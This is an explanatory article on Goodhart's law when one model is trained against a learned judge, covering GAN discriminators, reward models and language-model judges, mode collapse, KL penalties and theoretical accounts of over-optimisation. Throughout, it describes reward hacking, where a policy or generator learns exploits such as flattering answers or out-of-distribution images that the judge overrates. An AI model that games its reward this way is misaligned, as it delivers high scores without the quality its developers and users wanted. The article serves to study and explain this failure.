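# Goodhart's law in adversarial training: how a learned judge gets exploited

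## Proxies, learned judges and generative adversarial networks

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start working to raise it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, give his own wording, that an observed regularity in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a shorter version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

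Machine learning engineers often train one neural network to get a high score from a second one, and the first network can score well without producing what the score was meant to measure. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, in which one network makes images and another estimates whether they are real. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a language model to score well with a learned model of human preferences.

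The *true objective* is what the designers want, such as realistic images or correct answers, and a *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for it. A *judge* is a learned model whose score is the training target for another model. An *exploit* is an output that the judge scores highly even though it fails the true objective. *Reward hacking* is training that raises the proxy through exploits.

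### Why train against a learned judge

A program can verify that a chess game ended in mate or that a sum is right, but nobody has a formula for "looks like a photograph" or "is a good answer to this question". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call tasks without a direct check non-verifiable, and note that developers still mostly use a learned judge to supply the reward for them. People often cannot put their preferences into words, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origin of that technique to this problem. But people can supply examples of real photographs, or pick the better of two answers. A network can learn from those examples and choices, and another model is then trained to maximise its score.

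The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r\*(x, y) for the true value of output y for prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy, which here is the judge's score. The proxy is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true ranking of outputs. One misranked pair is enough, so presumably every trained judge is misspecified. This becomes a problem when optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*. Large inputs give it many ways to do this. Even a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 dimensions, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has pathologically high values along just one dimension.

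The more direct of the two ways to raise a model's score is to use the judge's derivatives. A neural network is differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change to each pixel of an image would change the judge's score. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing such derivatives, also calculates how the score depends on each parameter of the network that generated the image. Adjusting those parameters slightly in the direction given by the derivatives raises the score. This only works for outputs that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. Goodfellow (2016) explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that standard backpropagation therefore cannot train generators with discrete outputs, such as words.

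Developers of language models therefore mostly use reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the *policy*, samples several outputs, the judge scores each one, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The update doesn't use the judge's derivative. Liu and colleagues had their policies write eight answers at a time. They subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result determined how strongly the update favoured or disfavoured that answer. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy happens to sample it, so reinforcement learning finds exploits by trial and error, whereas the gradient method uses the judge's derivative to find them directly.

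### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that produces new samples resembling a given collection, such as photographs. Earlier generative models ran into probability calculations that were too hard to do exactly. Their design avoids these by training two networks at once. The *generator* G takes a vector of random noise z and turns it into an image G(z). The *discriminator* D takes an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x came from the collection rather than from G. The two share one objective, which D's updates raise and G's updates lower:

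$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term averages log D(x) over real images and reaches its maximum, zero, when D gives every real image a 1. The second averages log(1 − D(x)) over generated images and reaches its maximum, also zero, when D gives every generated image a 0. A discriminator that separates the two perfectly therefore gets V = 0, while one that outputs 1/2 for every image gets −log 4, or about −1.39. The generator affects only the second term, so it can lower V only by producing images that D rates as probably real.

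Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real images, and move D's parameters a small step up the gradient of V.
2. After k such steps, draw fresh noise and move G's parameters one small step down.

Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1. Training D to its optimum each time would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset D would overfit. They also warned against training G for long without updating D, because G then tends to turn many different noise vectors into the same image, a loss of variety now known as *mode collapse*. By 2016 Goodfellow preferred to update both networks simultaneously, one step each.

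The formula works poorly early in training, when the generated images are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty and the second term goes flat. Suppose a is the raw number that D computes before converting it into a probability. At D(G(z)) = 0.01, log(1 − D(G(z))) changes with a at a rate of only 0.01 in magnitude, so G learns almost nothing. The 2014 paper instead has G maximise log D(G(z)), which changes at a rate of 0.99 at the same point. Training has the same fixed point under both versions.

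Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition drives both to improve until nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine money. If the networks have unlimited capacity, the game has a matching solution in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the discriminator's gradient shows the generator how to change its output, whereas real police don't show counterfeiters how to improve their forgeries. Goodfellow acknowledged this in 2016, writing that the discriminator can also be seen as a teacher who shows the generator how to improve.

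### Reward models and language-model judges

A *reward model* is a judge that learns from preferences, and its score is the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's score. The fitting usually follows the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

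$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores two points more than its rival should win about 88% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other, and only for the kinds of answers that people compared.

In the last step, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and a *KL penalty* is applied before the update. The penalty is based on how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The policy then maximises its average reward minus β times that distance, where β sets the penalty's strength. Liu and colleagues set β to zero by default because they saw no improvement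 from the penalty.

A *language-model judge* is a general model with a prompt, used in place of a purpose-built scorer. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the prompt contains the user's query, the policy's output and one criterion from a list. The judge answers True or False, and a True earns the weight the designers assigned to that criterion. Liu and colleagues instead asked for a whole-number grade from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge evenly split between 6 and 7 gives a reward of 6.5. Lambert treats language-model judges as a type of reward model, and the difference is small for the policy, which receives a number either way.

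| | Discriminator | Reward model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its standard | Real data and the generator's current outputs | Human or machine preferences between answers | General training, plus a prompt with criteria |
| Score | Probability that the input is real | A number that has meaning relative to other answers | A verdict or a grade |
| Usual route to the trained model | Gradients through the judge | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
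| During the other model's training | Learns at every step | Usually fixed | Usually fixed |

The last row matters most for Goodhart's law. A *frozen judge* keeps its parameters fixed while another model trains against it, whereas an *updated judge* keeps learning from that model's current outputs. If training finds an exploit, a frozen judge keeps scoring it highly on every later step. A GAN's discriminator is updated, so its next batch includes similar images labelled "fake", and its score for them should fall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew this contrast in 2016, describing the usual reward function as a static object that cannot respond when a learner games it. The paper suggested making the reward an agent that looks for situations the learner rates highly and a human rates low, and it compared this to GANs. It added that the checking agent must be more powerful than the learner.

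These practices are customary but not required. Developers can retrain a reward model on fresh human feedback while the policy is learning. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that even then the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Early in training, a higher proxy score usually goes with better output. Past some point it may not, and optimising beyond that point is called *over-optimisation*. The proxy score keeps rising, so it can't show when this happens. Only a *hidden measure*, a trusted check that the model is never rewarded on, can reveal it.

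In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, each of which can arise between a generator and a discriminator. The made-up cases below illustrate them, with realistic images as the goal and the discriminator's score as the proxy.

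In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the true value plus random error, so selecting for high scores selects for error as well as quality. Say a user generates 10,000 images and keeps the few that D scores highest. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, an image that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this. The effect is mild here because the selected images are still better than the rest, but that depends on how common very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common very large values are. When true quality has the heavier tail, selection keeps helping. As the tail of the error gets heavier, selection becomes useless and then harmful, because huge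 errors dominate the top scores.

The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose D was trained on sharp photographs and the blurry output of a generator early in its training. Within that range, sharper images are more realistic. Long training against that same D could produce images that are sharper than any photograph and covered in fine texture, which D could score only by extrapolating. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, D has learned a simplified rule that was accurate only near its data. In a *regime change*, D's rule was right for the range it was trained on, but the real relationship is different beyond some threshold. A more flexible discriminator might help with the first problem, but would do little for the second without new data.

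In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, and acting on the proxy breaks the correlation. Suppose a camera compressed all the real photographs, leaving faint square blocks that the generated images lack. D learns to give higher scores to images that have these blocks. G's updates then add blocks to its images, which raises their score without making the faces look any better.

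In the *adversarial* variant, another party with a different goal knows what the proxy is. For example, a website might use a frozen discriminator to filter out fake photographs. If a forger trains a generator against a copy of the discriminator and uploads whatever passes, a high score on the site becomes partly a sign of forgery.

Hennessy and Goodhart work through a case like the forger's with exact numbers. A statistician fits a linear prediction rule to honest data and publishes it, and the people it then scores alter their data at a cost. If shifting a variable by a costs (c/2)a², a person facing coefficient b will shift it by b/c and gain b²/c in predicted score. With b = 3 and c = 1, every prediction comes out 9 too high. The statistician can subtract the 9 in advance because the costs are public and everyone shifts by the same amount. This correction isn't available for a GAN, where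 the generator incurs no penalty for changing a pixel. The KL penalty in language-model training is the closest equivalent, but it grows with distance from the reference model whether the policy has moved towards better answers or towards exploits.

### Is the generator an adversary?

The literature uses the word "adversarial" loosely. Goodfellow and colleagues call the discriminator the adversary because it opposes the generator, although the name "generative adversarial network" suggests that the generator is the adversary. Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial uses "adversarial" to describe the game between the two networks, in which each network's cost depends on parameters that only the other controls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* writes of a learner's "adversarial relationship with its reward function", meaning that the learner will take any route to high reward.

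Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant also requires an agent that has its own goal and acts on knowledge of the proxy. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, is stricter, requiring the opponent to have a model of its victim and intentionally select cases where the victim's own model does badly. A generator has no intentions, and no goal apart from the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for, and reserves the name "optimizer" for systems that internally search through options against an explicit objective. An ordinary generator turns noise into an image in one pass through its layers, and the search happens in the training algorithm.

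Arguably, intentions don't matter, because the gradient through D carries more exact information about D's weak spots than most forgers ever have, and in the minimax game G's gain is exactly D's loss. FAR.AI's essay leans toward this view, accepting that the "adversary" may be just stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training algorithm, and treating exploitation of the judge as part of what such training rewards.

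The discriminator's loss does not measure what the designers want. The discriminator makes an error whenever it classifies a generated image as real, but if the image is realistic, the designers want that error. Training rewards the generator equally for a realistic image and for an unrealistic one that exploits the discriminator, as long as both get the same score. Which one the generator learns to produce depends on which is easier to reach.

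Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme has a better place for this within the adversarial class, the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator ties an incentive to the proxy, so the agent's new goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's proxy. A generator is the special case in which the old goal is zero. On their account, when such an agent works by selection and not by changing causes, the result is an extremal effect or a worse regressional one. A generator that drifts into images unlike anything D has seen therefore fits the extremal variant, with the training algorithm supplying the pressure. The word "adversarial" adds little to the explanation of this case and fits the forger much better.

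*Robust Delegation*, part of a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. Hard optimisation could then select an adversary that nobody put there. The essay predicts that this adversarial form of Goodhart's law will appear last as optimisation gets stronger, after the regressional, causal and extremal forms. The argument is about what is possible in principle, and it seems more relevant to a large language-model policy than to an image generator.

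A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the "adversarial" class is itself far too broad. It also argues that this class concerns agents while the regressional and extremal ones are statistical, so it is hard to show that the four classes exclude each other or cover everything. The post questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law, since a noisy measure can stay just as informative at the top of its range. It ultimately keeps the adversarial class but proposes subdividing it. Manheim replied that the original paper had acknowledged the class was less clear than the others, and that his later work traces every multi-agent failure back to a single-agent one, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as the cause. If that is right, "adversarial" identifies the source of the pressure on the proxy, but one of the other variants is still needed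 to explain why the proxy failed.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) distinguishes between exploitation that emerges from optimisation and exploitation that adversarial inputs elicit, and the word "attacker" here applies only to the second kind. An attacker is a person who sets out to make a judge or another model fail, or a program that someone runs for that purpose, such as a search for tiny changes to an image that flip a classifier's verdict. A generator or policy in ordinary training is not an attacker, even when its training ends in exploits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that most work on adversarial examples lets the attacker construct any input, whereas a learning agent has to bring about its inputs within its environment. This restriction matters for a robot in front of a camera, but it is weak for a generator that sets every pixel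 or a language model that writes every word the judge will read.

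## Theory: optimising against a discriminator that has stopped learning

A discriminator learns to separate real data from the output of one particular generator. If its training stops while the generator's continues, its scores go out of date.

### The optimal discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability of output x in the data and q(x) its probability under the generator. With a finite number of possible outputs, the GAN objective is a sum over them:

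$$V = \sum_x \left[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\right]$$

Suppose D can take any value between 0 and 1 at each output, independently of its values elsewhere. We can then maximise each term separately. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which falls as D(x) rises and equals zero at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that the optimal discriminator gives an output the score D\* = p/(p + q), where p is the output's probability density in the data and q is its density under the generator. Rearranging gives D\*/(1 − D\*) = p/q, so the optimal score gives how many times more common an output is in the data than in the generator's samples. Goodfellow adds that a real discriminator estimates this ratio correctly only if it is optimal.

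Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C. The data contain them in proportions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the generator currently produces them in proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714, B 0.571 and C 0.167.

C scores low because this generator makes it five times as often as it appears in the real data, where it accounts for 10% of outputs. The low score doesn't mean that C looks fake. If the generator made C only 1% of the time, the optimal score for C would be 0.1/0.11, or 0.909.

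If D is frozen and the generator then becomes a perfect copy of the data, the correct score is 1/2 for everything, since real and generated outputs are equally common. The frozen D still returns 0.714, 0.571 and 0.167, so training against it pushes a perfect generator towards producing more A and less C.

### Why a fixed discriminator rewards collapse

The generator's average score is the sum of q(x)D(x) over all outputs, which is linear in q when D is fixed. Because a weighted average of fixed scores cannot exceed the highest of them, the generator does best against a frozen D by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output. In the example, a perfect copy of the data scores 0.602 on average, while a generator that produces only A scores 0.714. Actual training uses log D or log(1 − D) instead of D, but the average is still linear in q and the same output is still best.

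Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if D is optimal for the current generator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The table uses it as a hidden measure of how far each generator is from the data. The second row shows a generator 45% of the way from the original generator to one that produces only A.

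| Generator's proportions of A, B, C | Average score from the frozen D | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (original) | 0.398 | 0.110 |
| 0.56, 0.165, 0.275 | 0.540 | 0.047 |
| 1, 0, 0 (only A) | 0.714 | 0.216 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 (perfect copy) | 0.602 | 0 |

As the generator moves towards A, the frozen discriminator's score rises throughout. The distance falls at first, because the original generator produced too little of A, but it starts to grow somewhat before halfway and ends at about twice its initial value.

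The frozen D is thus reliable only for small changes to the generator. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) gives the general reason, which is that a change in the generator affects V both directly and through D's response. The second effect vanishes when D is exactly at its optimum, so the first small step is the same whether or not D will respond. D's response matters more as the generator moves further away.

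This explains why training the generator too much against an unchanged D leads to mode collapse, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow says that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, where the generator produces many images that share a colour or texture, or that show the same dog from different angles.

In the three-output example, D is optimal for the generator it trained against, and every A is a realistic output. The collapse happens because D scores one output at a time, so it cannot detect a lack of variety. Goodfellow recommends minibatch features as one remedy. These let the discriminator compare each output with a batch of others and detect samples that are unusually similar. The average score is then no longer linear in q.

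If we now retrain D on the collapsed generator, its optimal score for A falls to 0.5/1.5 = 0.333, while B and C, which the generator no longer makes, both get 1. With D frozen again, the generator's best response is to move to either B or C, since they score the same even though B is four times as common as C in the data. If it moves to B, the next retraining lowers B's score to 0.286 and raises A's to 1, and the generator moves again.

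Metz and colleagues observed this chase in a small experiment with data from eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from one cluster to another and never covered more than one at a time. They call each generator update a partial collapse towards a single point, because the update treats D as fixed.

Unrolling is meant to prevent collapse. It calculates how D would change over its next few updates and differentiates through those updates, so the generator's gradient includes D's response. With ten unrolled steps, the generator spread over all eight clusters. A second test used a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, made by stacking three handwritten digits. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average number of kinds produced rose from about 31 without unrolling to 327 with ten steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it rose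 from 628 to 817. This is fairly direct evidence that ignoring D's response contributes to collapse, although a larger discriminator also helped a lot.

Goodfellow describes the same problem as a confusion about the order of minimisation and maximisation. In the intended game, min over G of max over D, the generator must do well against a discriminator that responds to it, and the solution is to match the data distribution. If we swap the order, the generator responds to a given D and sends every noise vector to the output that D rates most likely to be real. Simultaneous gradient descent doesn't clearly favour either order. Goodfellow also notes that mode collapse occurs even in GANs built to minimise distances other than the standard one, which some researchers had blamed for it.

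### Outputs that neither distribution contains

The formula for D\* covers only outputs with some probability in the data or under the generator. For all other outputs, including nearly all possible 256 by 256 images, p and q are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and V does not depend on D(x). Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves D undefined there. But a neural network returns a number for every input, so its score at these points is an extrapolation from the inputs it trained on.

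Suppose the example has a fourth output, E, that appears in neither the data nor the original generator's output. Nothing in D's training constrains its score for E. If D happens to give E a score of 0.9, the generator's best response to the frozen D is to produce only E. This is worse than the collapse onto A because E is not a real kind of output. Producing it is an exploit, and an instance of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Retraining D would remove the exploit, because E would then have positive probability under q and zero probability under p, so its optimal score would be zero.

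A generator changes gradually, so it reaches E only if D's score rises along the way. That rise can itself be a product of extrapolation. Goodfellow warns that deep networks tend to extrapolate linearly and give extremely confident answers on inputs constructed to mislead them. He recommends one-sided label smoothing, which trains D to output about 0.9 instead of 1 on real data and so penalises very large raw scores. This may reduce the problem, but the training target still applies only to images that D sees, which do not include E.

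### The same argument for reward models

Linearity also holds when the judge isn't a discriminator. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply it to language models. If training maximises only average reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. They cite signs of this collapse in translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks, where optimised models lost fluency and variety. They stress that the collapse would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

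That describes the optimum, which training might never reach. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path towards it. In an idealised model of training, the probabilities q of two outcomes i and j change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i a_i - q_j a_j$$

where the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so common outcomes get larger updates. Say that two answers both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, while a third earns nothing and has the remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.7. The two good answers both have an advantage of 0.3, but their update signals are 0.12 and 0.09, and the more common answer pulls ahead of an equally good rival.

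Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective. The argument requires at least one worse outcome, because if all rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and training would change nothing. In a grid task with four equally good peaks, standard training concentrated on one peak, even with a bonus for randomness. Their alternative, which divides each reward by the outcome's probability, recovered all four.

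### What a KL penalty changes

The usual defence is the KL penalty. Let q₀ be the reference model's distribution and r(x) the judge's score. With a penalty of strength β, the policy maximises

$$\sum_x q(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)}$$

The second sum makes the objective curved in q, so the best policy is no longer a single point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Adding a multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and differentiating with respect to q(x), gives r(x) − β(log(q(x)/q₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for q(x) gives

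$$q^*(x) \propto q_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This form is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists used it before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

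Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers. The judge gives it 0.95 and gives everything else 0.6. The exploit's odds are multiplied by exp(0.35/β):

| Penalty strength β | Factor on the exploit's odds | Exploit's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 1,097 | 10% |
| 0.02 | about 40 million | 99.97% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the exploit about thirty times as common. The exploit becomes more likely than not when β falls below 0.038, the value at which 0.35/β equals the logarithm of the initial odds against it. The penalty therefore protects against exploits that are rare enough relative to their score advantage, but developers don't know the rarity or the score advantage beforehand. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

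*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Differences in score become exponential differences in probability, and at a penalty strength such as 0.001 the optimal policy effectively has one answer. The disagreement is over what counts as collapse. At β = 0.02 in the table, the ordinary answers together keep 0.03% of the probability, so they are still possible but a user would hardly ever see one.

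GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that two answers with equal scores keep the same relative probability as in the reference model, however small β is. They propose raising the reward of high-scoring answers that the reference model rarely produces. This makes sense if a high score means a good answer, but if the score is wrong, the same change would favour a rare exploit. Dividing rewards by probability, as Sinha and colleagues do, has the same weakness, because it also restores variety without correcting the judge.

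### The tail account

These arguments all start from particular scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a simple model to study more generally when selecting for a high proxy stops helping the true objective. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is an error. Optimisation means keeping only the candidates with the highest M. They examine how G, and its correlation with M, change as the selected share shrinks, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the true value.

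The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare:

| True value G | Error ξ | Effect of ever stricter selection on M |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | G keeps rising, though its correlation with M slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | G rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | G rises, then falls back to its starting average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
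| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

In a power law, the probability of an error above x falls only as a power of x, so very large errors are not that unusual. They can also make the best-scoring candidates worse than the others. Suppose the error's density falls as 1/x⁴ and we keep only candidates with M of at least 10. A candidate with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average 15. A candidate with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those average 13.5, for an expected M of 14.5. So among the candidates that pass, the worse one is expected to score higher. With an exponential error, both are expected to exceed the threshold by the same amount, so G levels off instead of falling.

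El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to give a rough warning about selecting too strictly. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counter-productive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to unfavourable error distributions. In one of their simulations, where both quantities followed power laws, the harm appeared only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

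The weak point is the assumption that a judge's errors are independent of quality. This is unlikely to hold, since an exploit is by definition a large positive error on a bad output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors have thicker tails for worse candidates. In this case the expected true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that G and the error are independent for two families of distributions. If the two are jointly normal and G varies more than the error, selection keeps raising G whether or not they are correlated. In the second case, G is exponential with an average of 1, and large errors tend to occur where G is small. Selecting for M above a high threshold m then drives the expected G towards zero, and does so faster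 when the error has a *thinner* tail. With the error's scale set to 1 and m = 10, the expected G is approximately 0.01 if the error's density falls as the third power and 0.001 if it falls as the fourth. Thick tails alone are therefore not a reliable measure of danger, because it also matters which outputs the errors fall on.

The tail of the score distribution also determines whether a KL penalty can work. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance. That policy almost always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score.

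Suppose a policy scores above 1,000 on one answer in 1,000, which adds at least about 1 to its average score. If the reference model exceeds a score t with probability 1/t³, the KL distance is only about 0.013. If that probability is exp(−t), the distance is about 0.99, and relying on rarer, larger scores doesn't reduce the distance needed for the same gain. The formula for q\* also fails in the first, heavy-tailed case, because the exponentiated scores have an infinite average, so the probabilities can't be made to sum to one.

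Kwa and colleagues prove the reverse for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit, provided that true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. They then scored random text with two open reward models, and 16,000 passages from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed.

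Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added roughly 0.02 to the average reward at a KL distance of 13.35, a very small gain for so large a divergence. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the proof also requires independence, which they think is probably violated in practice.

A discriminator's output never exceeds 1, and this bound rules out this catastrophic case. But a bounded score can still be exploited. The exploit in the KL example became dominant with a score of only 0.95.

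### The geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall of true reward without using tails. The paper assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with a fixed reward for each action in each situation. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is linear in this list. The possible lists form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

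Training by steepest ascent starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both increase. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to move along it, where the proxy still increases but the true reward may not.

We can see this in a one-step problem with three answers, where the occupancy measure is the share of each answer and the polytope is a triangle.

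| Answer | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model initially gives good, flattering and gibberish answers a third of the time each, for an average true value of 0.47. Steepest ascent on the judge's score first removes the gibberish and increases both other shares, until 56% of answers are flattering and 44% are good. The average true value is then 0.67. After that, the score can rise only by replacing good answers with flattering ones, which lowers the true value to 0.40. The judge correctly scores gibberish far below the other answers, but wrongly scores flattering answers slightly above good ones. Training removes the gibberish first because that difference in score is larger.

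In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The cases covered small grid worlds, randomly generated problems and decision trees, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The percentage depends on how they sampled the problems and is weak evidence of how often the same would happen in language-model training.

Their theory also gives a stopping rule. It first projects the proxy and true rewards onto the directions in which the policy can move. If the angle between the projected rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the projected proxy's length. In the example, the angle is about 47 degrees and the threshold is 0.55. The proxy gains 0.75 per unit while gibberish is disappearing and 0.14 afterwards, so the rule stops training at exactly the right point,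 when the gibberish is gone.

The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. It is pessimistic because it must guard against every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating the angle requires some access to the true reward, such as expert judgement.

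The geometric account fits a reward model better than a GAN because it requires the true objective to be an average over individual outputs, like the value of each answer above. A GAN's designers also want variety, which depends on the outputs as a whole, and the distance from the data in the A, B, C example is not an average over individual outputs. The account also assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route through the space of policies, but training a neural network adjusts its parameters, which may lead to a different path.

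## Theory: what a discriminator that keeps learning can still miss

Retraining the discriminator counteracts collapse, because the next discriminator gives a lower score to any output the generator makes too often. Under ideal conditions, this leads the generator to match the data distribution exactly. Real networks don't meet those conditions, so a generator can do well against a discriminator that keeps learning and still fall short of the true objective.

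### The ideal guarantee

Let C(G) be the highest value of V that any discriminator can reach against a generator G. C(G) is lowest only when the generator matches the data distribution exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if D reaches its optimum before every generator step and each step changes the generator's probabilities slightly in a direction that lowers C(G).

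The proof uses the same linearity that causes collapse when D is frozen. For any fixed D, the graph of V is a tilted plane. C(G) is the height of the highest plane at each point, and these heights form a bowl whose lowest point is the data distribution. The optimal D's plane is tangent to the bowl at the current generator. A small step down the plane therefore also leads down the bowl, but a long step can overshoot the bottom.

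Say the data are half A and half B, and the generator makes 80% A. The optimal D gives A a score of 0.385 and B a score of 0.714, so the generator shifts towards B. If we froze D, the generator would keep shifting until it made no A. If we keep retraining D, the gap between the two scores shrinks as the generator's share of A falls, and disappears at 50%.

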